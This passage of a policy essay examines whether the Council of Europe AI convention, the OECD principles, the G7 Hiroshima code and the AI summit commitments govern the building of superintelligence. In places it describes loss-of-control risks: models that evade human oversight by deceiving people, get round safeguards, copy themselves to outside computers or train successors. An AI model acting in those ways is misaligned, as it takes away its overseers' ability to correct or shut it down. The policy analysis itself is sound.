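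The narrower reading is therefore better. Article 16(4) does not cover building superintelligence as such, although it may cover using existing AI to build it. Even if the wider reading were correct, a government would only have to assess whether a ban is needed.

A stronger basis in the treaty for restricting the building of superintelligence may be Article 4, which requires parties to keep AI activities consistent with their human rights obligations. Those obligations include protecting the right to life, and European human rights law already requires governments to take reasonable steps against known threats to life. If a government had good evidence that a company's project could kill large numbers of people, it might have a legal duty to intervene. But the duty would come from older human rights treaties, and it would depend on evidence that experts still dispute. Article 4 does not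 specify how strong the evidence must be, or whether the company should stop building or just take more care.

Article 22 leaves each party free to give people wider protection than the convention requires, so a party could ban the building of superintelligence in its own law.

### Future and more capable systems

The convention's explanatory report says that the growing use of AI brings challenges that were "not yet foreseeable" when the drafters wrote the treaty. They tried to make it "future proof", partly through its lifecycle approach, and kept the definition of AI abstract so that the definition would stay valid as AI changed. The report also lists the Bletchley Declaration among the texts that inspired the negotiations.

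But neither the treaty nor the report mentions AI that is more capable than people. The serious risks the report names include discrimination, damage to democratic processes and the use of AI for repression. General wording can still apply to unforeseen dangers, and it should work well enough for next year's chatbots. It may work less well for superintelligence, because many of the treaty's safeguards depend on people noticing and correcting problems, which a loss of control would prevent.

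### Consultation, reporting and oversight

Article 23 creates a Conference of the Parties, made up of representatives of every party. They can discuss problems with the treaty, consider changes to it, exchange information about new technology, hold public hearings and help to settle disputes. The Secretary General of the Council of Europe calls a meeting when necessary, and must do so if a majority of the parties asks for one.

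The Conference can recommend how to interpret the treaty, for example by stating that using AI to build more capable AI counts as a "use" under Article 16(4). According to the explanatory report, such recommendations are not legally binding, but parties should take them into account in good faith. The Conference cannot license or forbid an AI project, and it is much weaker than the Executive Council in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty.

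Each party must report to the Conference within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on how it applies the treaty to public authorities and private companies. Article 25 also requires parties to share relevant information, as appropriate, about AI that could significantly affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This duty covers risks that have arisen in research, despite the treaty's research exemption. If a government learned that an experimental model had escaped its developers' control, it could not use the exemption to justify withholding that information. It might still cite national security, or argue that sharing the information would not be appropriate.

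Article 26 requires each party to oversee its own compliance through at least one independent and impartial body with the necessary powers, expertise and resources. A government can give this job to an existing authority, such as its data protection regulator. The treaty does not provide for international inspectors, so the other parties depend largely on what each government reports about itself.

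Article 19 requires parties to "seek to ensure" that important questions about AI receive proper public discussion and consultation, as appropriate. The explanatory report mentions citizen juries and public hearings as possible methods. Whether to build superintelligence is surely an important question, so a campaigner could reasonably cite Article 19 to ask a government for a national debate. The government would not have to follow the result.

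### The four questions

The treaty covers systems beyond human ability only because its definition of AI is broad enough to include nearly all AI systems. It does not mention or describe superintelligence, and it contains no capability threshold.

The convention partly covers development and training. The AI lifecycle it applies to includes both, but its research exemption excludes much of the work done before release.

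The convention does not forbid building superintelligence, permit it, or set conditions on it. Article 16(4) concerns uses of AI and requires only an assessment. Article 16(2) obliges parties to require testing, where appropriate, before a system is first used, but by then the system already exists. Article 13 encourages governments to provide supervised settings for developing AI, but the treaty does not require developers to get permission to work outside them.

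The convention does not assign anyone the decision on whether to build superintelligence. Each party decides which uses of AI are unacceptable, and the Conference of the Parties can only advise.

The convention therefore does not address any part of the question of whether to build superintelligence, and it does not presuppose that superintelligence will be built. The preamble mentions the benefits of AI in general, but no article depends on superintelligence ever existing. If governments banned superintelligence, the housing office would still have to assess its ranking system and answer complaints.

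## What the OECD principles and the G7 Hiroshima Process ask for

The Council of Europe took its definition of AI from the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), better known as the OECD AI Principles, which was the first standard on AI that governments adopted together. In 2023 the G7, a group of seven large democracies that meets with the EU, built on these principles in its Hiroshima Process, which is mainly for organisations that develop the most advanced AI. Both texts are voluntary, but the G7's code of conduct, unlike the convention, includes a sentence on what organisations should not develop.

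### The OECD's ten provisions

More than 50 experts from government, business, trade unions, universities and civil society worked on the principles between September 2018 and February 2019, and ministers adopted them in May 2019. The first five provisions are principles for everyone involved with AI, especially the people and organisations that develop or run it. The other five are recommendations to governments.

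| Provision | What the OECD asks for |
|---|---|
| 1.1 Growth and well-being | Use AI to benefit people and the planet, for instance by reducing inequality |
| 1.2 Human rights and democratic values | Respect rights throughout a system's lifecycle and keep a capacity for human oversight |
| 1.3 Transparency | Make people aware that they are dealing with AI, and let those it harms challenge its output |
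| 1.4 Robustness, security and safety | Keep systems safe, with ways to override, repair or decommission them |
| 1.5 Accountability | Keep records of data and decisions, and manage risks in every phase |
| 2.1 Research and development | Consider public investment in trustworthy AI and encourage private investment |
| 2.2 Ecosystem | Foster access to data, computing power and knowledge |
| 2.3 Policy environment | Help trustworthy AI move from research into use |
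| 2.4 Skills and jobs | Prepare workers for change and aim to share the benefits of AI fairly |
| 2.5 International cooperation | Work together on technical standards and on ways to measure AI |

The OECD's list of lifecycle phases includes building a model, so the principles would apply to a laboratory that trained a superintelligence. Under Principle 1.5, the laboratory should manage the risks of training as well as those of later use. But the principles do not specify how much risk is too much, or what a laboratory should do if it cannot reduce the risk any further.

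The recommendations to governments mostly encourage development. Governments should consider long-term public investment in AI research, and their policies should support the move from the laboratory to the market. According to the preamble, AI needs a stable policy environment that "preserves economic incentives to innovate". A government could ban superintelligence and still follow all five recommendations for other AI. The recommendations on investment and deployment also apply only to "trustworthy" AI, so a government that thought superintelligence could never be trustworthy could refuse to fund it without going against them.

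The preamble also describes a well-informed, society-wide public debate as necessary to gain the benefits of AI and limit its risks. Such a debate could cover whether to build superintelligence, but the OECD does not make anyone responsible for holding it or acting on the result.

### What the revisions changed

The OECD has revised the recommendation twice. In November 2023 it changed only the definition of an AI system. The 2019 definition covered systems that work towards "human-defined objectives", and the new one covers systems with "explicit or implicit objectives". The OECD made the change to keep the definition technically accurate and to cover generative AI, which produces content such as text and images. The new wording also better fits a system whose training gave it goals that nobody chose, which is one way people fear losing control of a superintelligence. The change has effects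 beyond the recommendation because the EU, the United States and the UN also use the definition, according to the OECD's overview of the principles.

The second revision, on 3 May 2024, was broader. Ministers added passages on misinformation, misuse and environmental sustainability, and clarified what developers should tell the public about their systems. They expanded the text on risk management and moved it to the principle on accountability. They also added the clause on overriding, repairing and decommissioning AI systems.

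The OECD has not revised the text again since then. Its digital policy committee must report by May 2029 on whether the text is still relevant, and at least every ten years after that. The 2029 deadline falls more than a year after the end of the period in the AI Futures Project's forecast, but the committee could report earlier. The OECD can also change the text quickly when its members agree. In 2023, its Council adopted the new definition about three weeks after the committee approved it on 16 October.

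### Override, repair or decommission

In the OECD text, Principle 1.4(b) comes closest to addressing whether to build superintelligence. It states that "mechanisms should be in place, as appropriate," so that people can override, repair or safely decommission AI systems as needed if they risk causing undue harm or behave in undesired ways.

The clause deals with loss of control more directly than any article of the Council of Europe convention. If developers followed it perfectly, nobody would run an AI system that people could not shut down. But it is a rule for existing systems, because nobody can override or repair a system before it is built. The OECD's definition of the lifecycle supports this reading, since it places the decision to retire a system in the operation and monitoring phase.

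The best argument for a wider reading of Principle 1.4(b) is that developers have to prepare the mechanisms in advance. If nobody knew how to make a superintelligence that people could switch off, a developer could not build one and still follow the principle. Similarly, a requirement that every lift have an emergency brake prohibits a lift that no brake could stop, without settling whether a building should have a lift.

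That argument is reasonable, but the wording supports it only weakly. The OECD does not specify when the mechanisms must be ready, so a developer could train a system first and work on the off switch before release. The words "as appropriate" also let the developer judge which mechanisms are needed. And it may be impossible to know whether an off switch works on a superintelligence until someone has built one, whereas engineers can test a lift's brake on an empty lift. A rule that settled whether to build would have to deal with that uncertainty, for example by requiring an outside body to approve the mechanism before training.

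The OECD's background notes describe the clause as covering override, repair and decommissioning "by human interaction", but the clause itself doesn't include that phrase. A company could therefore argue that it complies by having one AI system monitor another and shut it down, with no person involved at the time.

### The Hiroshima principles and code

The G7 began the Hiroshima Process at its summit in Japan in May 2023. On 30 October its leaders announced two documents, a set of eleven guiding principles and a code of conduct. The principles are for organisations that develop, deploy or use advanced AI, as the National Law Review explained at the time, whereas the code is for developers. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* turns the principles into eleven actions, with guidance on each:

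1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout development, including before and during release.
2. Look for weaknesses, incidents and misuse after release.
3. Publish what systems can do, where they fall short and how people should use them.
4. Share information about risks and incidents with other developers, governments and researchers.
5. Adopt and publish policies for managing risk.
6. Protect models and data against theft and insider threats.
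7. Help users to identify AI-generated content, for instance with watermarks.
8. Give priority to research on reducing risks.
9. Give priority to AI that addresses major problems such as climate change and disease.
10. Help to develop international technical standards.
11. Manage training data carefully, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

The code applies to "the most advanced AI systems", including foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. This phrase is better evidence of coverage than the OECD's general definition, because it clearly includes a superintelligence and would not include a spam filter. But it describes a system's rank among its contemporaries, so some systems will always qualify, as the chatbots of 2023 did. The code has no capability threshold, meaning a level of ability beyond which further measures apply.

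The G7 presented the code as a stopgap for organisations to follow while governments develop "more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". It called the list of actions a "living document", and in October 2023 the G7 leaders promised to review and update both the code and the guiding principles (G7, 2023). In 2026 the OECD revised the questionnaire that organisations use to report on the code, but the code still has the same eleven actions.

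### "Should not develop or deploy"

Before listing actions, the code states that organisations "should not develop or deploy advanced AI systems in ways that" undermine democratic values, facilitate terrorism, promote criminal misuse or are particularly harmful to individuals or communities. The last item in this passage, which is the most relevant to superintelligence, covers developing or deploying AI in ways that "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights". The G7 describes all of these as "not acceptable".

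The word "develop" means that this sentence covers training as well as release. The Council of Europe's negotiators dropped development from their provision on bans, and Principle 1.4(b) is about systems that already exist. A campaigner could therefore argue from the G7's wording that building superintelligence with present methods would pose a substantial risk to safety, and that organisations should not do it until they have better methods. That would amount to a conditional ban, much like the one in the *Statement on Superintelligence*.

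How the code applies depends on the word "substantial", which it does not define. Suppose a company's own scientists estimate a one in a hundred chance that a planned model will escape human control. Many people would call that substantial for a disaster affecting millions. The company might reply that it expects to reduce the risk during training, or that a rival would otherwise build the same model with less care. The code contains no figure, test or list of examples that would settle the matter.

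The G7 code also does not appoint anyone to judge whether a project poses a substantial risk, so each company decides for itself. Two companies could reach opposite conclusions about the same plan and both claim to follow the code. By contrast, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require inspectors to approve a medium-sized training run before it began. The G7 code allows for "unique approaches" in different jurisdictions, so national governments can make their own rules, but it does not ask them to review any particular project.

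The words "in ways that" also focus the sentence on how an organisation develops a system rather than whether the system should exist. For most AI this is sensible, because the same model can be safe or dangerous depending on how carefully its developer works. If superintelligence would be dangerous however carefully a company built it, the sentence would rule out building it altogether. But someone would first have to show that it would be, and experts disagree about this.

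The sentence is therefore best read as a general standard of care. It could support a decision against building superintelligence, but it does not require one. Its position in the code weakens it further, because none of the eleven actions repeats it and the OECD's questionnaire for companies is organized around those actions.

Seven months later, at the Seoul summit, the companies addressed part of this problem when each committed to setting its own risk thresholds.

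### Models that copy themselves or train other models

Action 1 lists seven kinds of risk that developers should test for, such as help with making weapons and threats to democracy. Another is the risk of models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models".

A model that could copy itself to other computers might keep running after its developer shut down the original. A model that could train other models might produce a more capable successor and so begin recursive self-improvement. The G7 thus mentioned two possible routes to a loss of control as early as 2023, although the code does not use that term or mention AI that is more capable than people.

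The Hiroshima code of conduct asks developers to "devote attention", "as appropriate", to the risks of models copying themselves or training other models. Developers should test for these risks at several points in the lifecycle and reduce any they find. The code does not ask them to stop if a test shows that a model can copy itself. The hypothetical law in *From Slaves to Synths?* would prohibit systems capable of unrestricted self-replication, whereas the code would let a developer keep such a system if it took suitable precautions. The G7 had some reason to be cautious, because developers routinely use one model to help train another, and a ban on training other models would have stopped a lot of harmless work.

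The timing of the tests matters more for superintelligence. The code asks for testing "in particular before deployment and placement on the market", and Action 3 asks companies to publish tests of whether a system is fit to move beyond the development stage. Both checks come at the end of development, when the company has already built the system and it might escape during the test. The code does ask developers to test in secure environments, which would help if those environments were secure enough.

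The G7 seems to have had disasters smaller than extinction in mind. The last risk on its list is a chain reaction that could harm up to a whole city, community or field of activity, whereas people who want a ban on superintelligence worry about harm to everyone. A developer could still treat extinction as a safety risk under the code, but the G7's examples don't include it.

Action 9 encourages companies to build some kinds of advanced AI, especially for climate, health and education. It does not require superintelligence, since a company could follow it by developing a narrow system for finding drugs. But supporters of superintelligence who argue that it would cure diseases could cite this action.

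### What organisations report

In 2024 the G7 asked the OECD to find a way to monitor whether organisations follow the voluntary code, and the OECD opened a reporting framework in February 2025. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* explains that organisations answer a standard set of questions about how they carry out the code's eleven actions, and that the OECD publishes the answers.

The questionnaire has seven sections, which the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* lists:

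- identifying and evaluating risks
- managing risks and securing information
- reporting publicly on advanced systems
- governing the organisation and handling incidents
- labelling AI-generated content
- researching safety and social risks
- advancing human and global interests

The original version of the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* begins by asking how the organisation itself defines or classifies risks, "such as unreasonable risks". The G7 thus leaves each company to choose the standard and then describe how it meets it. Another question asks how the organisation tests whether a system is fit to move beyond development. A company trying to build superintelligence could answer both questions fully and honestly, and the answers would be useful to outsiders, but they would not show that anyone else had agreed to the project.

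The OECD published the first 19 reports in April 2025 (OECD, *A milestone in international AI transparency*), and 25 organisations had taken part by May 2026, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. On 28 May 2026 the OECD launched version 2.0, which replaced the free-text format with a mix of multiple-choice and written answers. The new version has separate questions for organisations that develop models, build applications or only use AI, and it covers newer technology such as AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. It was designed partly to attract smaller businesses (OECD, 2026), and more than 50 organisations had promised to use it by the launch.

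By 30 November 2026, the OECD's public list contained 60 reports from about 44 organisations. Thirty-five of the reports dated from 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reported in both 2025 and 2026. Amazon, which reported in 2025, had promised a new report, and the French developer Mistral AI had promised its first, but neither was on the list. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers had never reported.

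Much of the recent growth in reports came from organisations that will never build a frontier model. The 2026 reports include one from RATP, which runs the Paris metro, and one from a preparatory school in South Korea. These reports fit the OECD's aim of spreading good practice, and a transport company's use of AI can affect many people. For superintelligence, though, the number of reports is a poor measure of progress, because one from Meta would reveal more than ten from small consultancies.

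Readers also have to take the reports largely on trust, because the OECD does not review or verify them before publication. In a notice on its list, the OECD warns that taking part does not certify that an organisation complies with the code.

The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025) is the main study of the reports. It analyses the first round, which included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as well as telecommunications companies, research bodies and schools. According to Zawya's summary, *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025), leading developers are taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure, and their evaluation methods are increasingly sophisticated. This is encouraging, but participation was voluntary and the organisations described their own practices. Companies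 with weak safety practices had good reason not to take part, so the results probably make the industry look more careful than it is. The OECD plans another review of reports received by 1 September 2026.

### What the G7 agreed at Evian

The G7 leaders had a chance to go further at their summit in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June 2026. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined them for a working session. According to *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026), this was the first time that leaders of such companies had done so. Three days before the summit, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two of its most advanced models on national security grounds, and the company shut them down worldwide. Other governments therefore arrived worried about losing access to American AI.

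The leaders adopted nine statements, on subjects from cancer to drug trafficking, but none was devoted to AI. Their only agreed text on frontier models is a paragraph in the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026). It refers to the rapid advance of these models and makes three requests:

- Finance ministers and central bank governors should discuss the opportunities and risks of AI, including for finance, productivity and jobs.
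- The G7's group of cyber experts should, as appropriate, share more information and identify best practices.
- Cybersecurity agencies should talk more with other G7 groups.

These requests are for officials to work on the effects of models that companies have built or soon will build. They do not deal with training, and the paragraph does not mention loss of control. Newswav's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards* reported that the leaders discussed safeguards and access to advanced AI at more length in their meetings but did not agree on a joint declaration about them.

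The phrase "impartial evaluations and common standards" comes from the G7's *Leaders' call on a safer digital space for minors* (2026), where the purpose of the evaluations is "to objectively evaluate impact on minors' safety". The passage is about protecting children from harmful chatbots and other online services. It describes such standards as useful for research but doesn't commit anyone to adopt them for frontier models in general. Bitter quotes the phrase and writes that the leaders unanimously agreed to it for assessing AI models, which can give the impression that they agreed on more at the summit than they did.

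French President Emmanuel Macron went further than the agreed texts when he announced that a number of democracies would build a platform to set common standards for AI and share information about security (*Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*, Macron, 2026). He wanted better regulation of frontier models "to prevent them from falling into the hands of authoritarian regimes" or of people who might threaten security. This concern is about who gets hold of powerful AI. A company that kept superintelligence away from every authoritarian government could still lose control of it.

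*G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (techpartner.news, 2026) described another plan, to give "trusted partners" outside the United States access to advanced American models. This plan too concerned how AI is distributed after companies have built it.

Sam Altman of OpenAI called for an international forum where countries could draw up limits on AI, and argued that safety should not be left to technology companies, WGAU reported. AI companies also offered to share some oversight responsibilities with governments through common standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) argues that governments should accept the offer but bring in civil society and make the standards enforceable. Enforceable standards would improve on the Hiroshima code, but they would help settle whether to build superintelligence only if they applied before training and allowed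 someone to refuse permission.

### Ministers before and after the summit

The G7's digital ministers met before and after Evian. In their May declaration (G7, 2026), they promised a "pro-innovation approach" to the risks of AI, including design flaws, weak cybersecurity and help with chemical, biological and radiological weapons. They also praised the revised reporting framework and planned talks on how to compare methods of assessing risk. Companies and governments cannot agree on a limit while they measure risk differently, so these talks could eventually help supply the missing definition of "substantial".

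In September, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had discussed an international AI safety organisation with other governments (The Canadian Press, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026).

The digital ministers met again online on 20 October. The French chair's statement noted that unintended behaviour in frontier models could lead to loss of control, according to a Japanese-language report, *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026). Ministers discussed measures that developers could take at every stage of development, including before and during release. This wording is almost the same as that of Action 1 of the 2023 code. They also considered a high-level group to coordinate the G7's work if frontier AI advanced suddenly, but did not decide to create one.

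A group like that could become a place where governments discuss whether a particular project should go ahead, but the chair's statement doesn't give it that task. 春夏冬 points out that the ministers were discussing how to manage frontier AI across borders, whereas Communist members of Japan's parliament had asked their government to seek an international halt to its development.

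## What the AI summits declared, from Bletchley to New Delhi

The G7's digital ministers discussed loss of control in October 2026, but it had already come up in November 2023 at Bletchley Park, where Britain hosted the first in a series of international AI summits. Later summits were held in Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026). Governments adopted a non-binding declaration at each summit, but by the third they had dropped the wording on catastrophe and control. At Seoul, sixteen companies promised not to build a model at all if they could not keep its risks low enough. That promise comes closer to addressing whether to build superintelligence than anything the governments adopted at the four summits.

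| Text | Worst harm | Problem of control | What the signatories undertook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | "serious, even catastrophic" | "issues of control" | To study the risks together and "as appropriate act" |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders) | Not described | Not mentioned | To support safety institutes and research |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | "severe risks" | Models that "evade human oversight" | To work on thresholds for severe risk |
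| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (companies) | "severe risks" | Not mentioned | To set thresholds, and not to build if they cannot stay below them |
| Paris statement | Not described | Not mentioned | To widen access and study AI's effects on jobs and energy |
| New Delhi declaration | Not described | Not mentioned | To cooperate, taking note of voluntary projects |

### Bletchley and catastrophic harm

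At Bletchley, governments including those of the United States and China agreed that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists two possible causes, misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that a system might not do what people want. The governments added that the models' abilities are hard to predict because nobody fully understands them. People who want to ban superintelligence make much the same argument.

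The declaration's definition of "frontier" AI would include a superintelligence. It covers general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the abilities of the most advanced models of the day, with no upper limit, along with some narrow systems that could cause harm. The phrase "the most advanced AI systems", which the G7 used the same week, would include a superintelligence too. In the declaration, governments also affirmed that people should design, develop and use AI safely, so the text applies to training as well as use.

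In the Bletchley Declaration, governments described the danger of AI in strong words but promised only to cooperate to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on it. The declaration sets no rule on whether to build superintelligence. "Act" is broad enough to include a joint halt, but the declaration does not specify what action governments would take or what would trigger it. Their agenda was to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop national safety policies, which each country would write for itself and which could differ between countries.

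Under the declaration, developers of unusually powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, to be met mainly through testing. Governments also encouraged them to be open about how they plan to measure, monitor and reduce dangerous abilities. A company could do all this and still build a superintelligence, because the measures apply to whatever it has decided to build.

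The governments wanted to keep their understanding of the risks up to date "as capabilities continue to increase", so they evidently expected AI to keep advancing. This is only weak evidence that they assumed superintelligence would be built, since a government that banned it would still need to understand the AI systems it allowed.

### Seoul and the thresholds for severe risk

Governments adopted two texts at the second summit, which the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces in full. The first, from a small group of leaders that did not include China's, treats safety, innovation and inclusivity as "interrelated goals". It does not mention catastrophic harm or loss of control. In an annex, the leaders planned an international network on the science of AI safety. They wanted AI safety institutes, which are public bodies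 that study and test advanced models, to take part.

The ministers' statement, issued the following day, is much more specific. The ministers wrote of "severe" risks, a milder word than "catastrophic", but they described two kinds in detail. One comes from models that could give real help to non-state groups in making or using chemical or biological weapons. The other comes from models that are able or inclined to "evade human oversight", for example by deceiving people, getting round safeguards, or copying and adapting themselves without permission. An evaluator could design tests from that description, which would have been hard to do with Bletchley's "issues of control". Governments therefore made some progress on this subject between the first summit and the second.

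The ministers also planned to work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without suitable safeguards. The UK government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, said that countries were agreeing for the first time to develop "shared risk thresholds". The ministers' own wording was more cautious: they had "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in France.

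Finished thresholds would have left open whether to build superintelligence. A model that crossed one would have needed safeguards, but the ministers did not decide what should happen if no safeguard was good enough. Shared thresholds would still have been useful, because they could have defined the "substantial" risk that the G7's code of conduct leaves undefined, and a later treaty could have required a halt above them.

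In the statement, ministers recognised their role in setting up frameworks to manage the risks of "commercially or publicly available" frontier models. These frameworks would not necessarily cover a superintelligence that a company kept inside its own laboratory and used only for research. The passage on thresholds is not restricted to commercially or publicly available models.

The ministers also chose different verbs for different topics. In the part on safety they "recognize", "acknowledge", "affirm" and "plan". They reserve "committed" for the parts on innovation and inclusivity, where they are committed to "supporting and promoting advancements in AI technologies". The difference is only political, but it suggests that governments found it easier to promise support for AI development than to promise limits on it.

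Before the French summit, ministers had looked forward to the final version of an international scientific report on AI safety and a set of proposals on thresholds. The report came out a week before the summit, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The statement that governments adopted in Paris contained no thresholds.

### The companies' promise not to build

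On the first day of the Seoul summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA's archive of AI laws and policies includes the full text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). In the extreme, the companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below certain thresholds.

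The promise is the last step in a longer procedure:

1. The company sets thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless it adequately reduced them.
2. It assesses the risks of its models throughout their lifecycle and monitors how close they are to a threshold.
3. It applies safeguards, such as changing how a model behaves or protecting it better against theft.
4. It continues to develop or deploy the model only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold.
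5. If no safeguards can achieve that, it does not develop or deploy the model.

The Seoul text is stronger than anything in the G7's code because it requires each company to set thresholds in advance, explain how it chose them and publish examples of intolerable situations. Outsiders can then compare the company's conduct with its own standard. Beth Barnes, who runs METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, welcomed the thresholds as "red lines" in the UK government's press release on the agreement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*.

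The promise covers development as well as release, as does the G7's sentence on substantial risks. If a company discovered halfway through training that its model was too dangerous and that no safeguard would help, it would have to stop, even if it never planned to sell the model.

### Who sets the threshold

Each company sets its own risk thresholds and should take advice on them from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate". The US government might advise OpenAI, for example, and the Chinese government might advise Zhipu.ai. The commitments give no comparable role to the governments of countries without a frontier developer, although an AI system that escaped human control could harm people there too.

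The thresholds should also align with relevant international agreements that a company's home government has joined, which gives governments an indirect way to influence the thresholds. If the United States joined a treaty limiting AI ability, American companies would have to account for that limit in their thresholds. For now, the clause probably matters most for weapons, because treaties such as the Biological Weapons Convention already ban them.

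Companies can also choose which dangers to cover. The commitments require thresholds for "severe risks" but do not list those risks or mention loss of control. A company could therefore set thresholds only for weapons and cyberattacks. It could then train a superintelligence, stop it from helping with either, and stay within its own limits even if it had no reliable way to shut the system down. Another company might consider that intolerable and refuse to train the same system.

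In the British press release, Yi Zeng, who directs the Center for Long-term AI in China, raised the problem of differing thresholds. He wanted them to be "interoperable", so that safety measures would protect people outside the company that adopted them. The thresholds that ministers hoped to propose before the Paris summit could have helped with this.

The main argument for letting companies choose their own thresholds is that the science is young. The commitments allow thresholds to depend on a model's abilities, estimates of risk, existing safeguards or the setting in which people will use the model, and nobody knew in 2024 which of these would work best. A single fixed limit could have been wrong, and companies learn from one another's attempts. This is a good reason for flexible methods, but a weaker one for letting a company decide how much risk other people should bear.

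### Who checks

The company also decides whether it has crossed a threshold. It should consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate". It should also explain "how, if at all," governments, academics and the public take part in assessing its models and its compliance, so it could truthfully answer that they take no part.

Companies must be open about how they carry out the commitments, except where publishing information would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit for society. They should share more detail privately with trusted actors, including their home governments. The commitments do not entitle those governments to inspect a laboratory or veto a training run.

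Suppose a company sets its risk threshold at a model that can copy itself to outside computers and resist being shut down. Tests midway through training show that its new model can copy itself. Some of the safety staff think the company's isolation measures will contain the model, and others doubt it. The managers side with the first group, record that the remaining risk is below the threshold, and continue training. They may be right, but they have a large financial stake in the decision and don't need anyone outside the company to agree with it.

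The commitments also share the G7 code's problem with timing. They call for risk assessments before and during training only "as appropriate", so a company could put off most of its tests until the model was finished. The promise not to develop a model would then have little effect, because the company would only have to decide whether to deploy it.

### What the promise amounts to

On the four questions, the commitments do better than any of the governments' summit declarations. They cover the development of models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, which includes superintelligence. They set a condition for building and assign the decision to each company. A reader who counts company pledges as international agreements could fairly conclude that at least one agreement partly addresses whether to build superintelligence.

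This is only a partial answer because the commitments require companies to have a stopping point but do not specify where it should be. They therefore do not determine whether building superintelligence is permitted. Governments arranged and announced the agreement but did not make its commitments themselves.

The companies that signed the promise not to build do not seem to have regarded it as an agreement against superintelligence. In the press release, Zhipu.ai's chief executive, Peng Zhang, praised the potential of artificial general intelligence, a term that usually means AI with roughly human ability at most tasks, and wrote of exploring it further with robust safety measures. In the text that contains the promise, the companies also commit to "develop and deploy frontier AI models" that help with the world's greatest challenges. The two commitments are consistent if the companies expected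 to find adequate safeguards nearly every time.

Yoshua Bengio, who later signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*, welcomed the companies' commitment to halt dangerous models "until they can make them safe". He thought a voluntary promise would not be enough and expected regulation to follow. Dan Hendrycks, then a safety adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI, described the commitments as a foundation for national laws. Such laws could also bind rivals that had set looser thresholds or none.

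### What became of the promise

The companies had until the Paris summit in February 2025 to publish safety frameworks with their thresholds. On 7 February, just before the summit, the UK government added more signatories to its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). MLex (2025) noted that the list now had significantly more Chinese companies, including MiniMax.

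By March 2025, twelve companies had published a policy, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Ten of them were among the original sixteen:

- Amazon
- Anthropic
- Cohere
- G42
- Google
- Meta
- Microsoft
- Naver
- OpenAI
- xAI

The other two were Magic and Nvidia. METR's list did not include IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, or Zhipu.ai, and it had no Chinese companies. About a month after the deadline, more than a third of the original signatories had not visibly kept the simplest part of their promise.

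The record looks better when companies are weighted by importance, because the list included the best-known American developers. But some of these policies predate the commitments. METR dates the first ones to September 2023, before either summit, and OpenAI had adopted its own that year. CSIS found that many companies had complied by the time of the Paris summit, but that none presented its framework there, showing new products instead.

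A published policy also does not prove that a company will stop when it reaches its threshold, and companies can rewrite their policies. Under the commitments, companies' approaches "may evolve" because the science is changing, provided the companies publicly explain the changes and the reasons for them.

This permission covers the approaches set out in paragraphs I to VIII, including paragraph IV's promise not to build. A company that gave up the promise and published its reasons could therefore argue that it was still following the commitments. Critics could reply that the company must still keep effective control of severe risks, since that is one of the outcomes the approaches are meant to achieve. The text supports both arguments, and no outside body is responsible for deciding between them. In practice, public criticism is the main penalty for weakening a policy, so it matters whether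 a company announces the change clearly or leaves readers to find it by comparing versions.

### Paris and the two refusals

The French government changed the size and purpose of the summit. CSIS reports that Britain had capped attendance at 100 people, whereas Paris drew more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries. President Macron wanted to present AI as an opportunity, and France announced more than €109 billion of investment in its AI sector. Participants discussed loss of human control at some of the roughly 100 side events, but the leaders gave it little attention.

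The result was a short *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence*, separate from the Paris Call of November 2026. Its main aims were to widen access to AI, limit its environmental harm, protect jobs and improve cooperation. Governments agreed to launch a platform for AI in the public interest and a network of observatories to study AI's effects on work, and promised to do more about AI's environmental impact.

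CSIS went a little too far in judging that AI safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents. One of the statement's priorities, quoted by Reuters, was to make AI "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". But listing safety among seven qualities is very different from warning of catastrophe. A government could meet this aim for hospital software and school chatbots without considering superintelligence.

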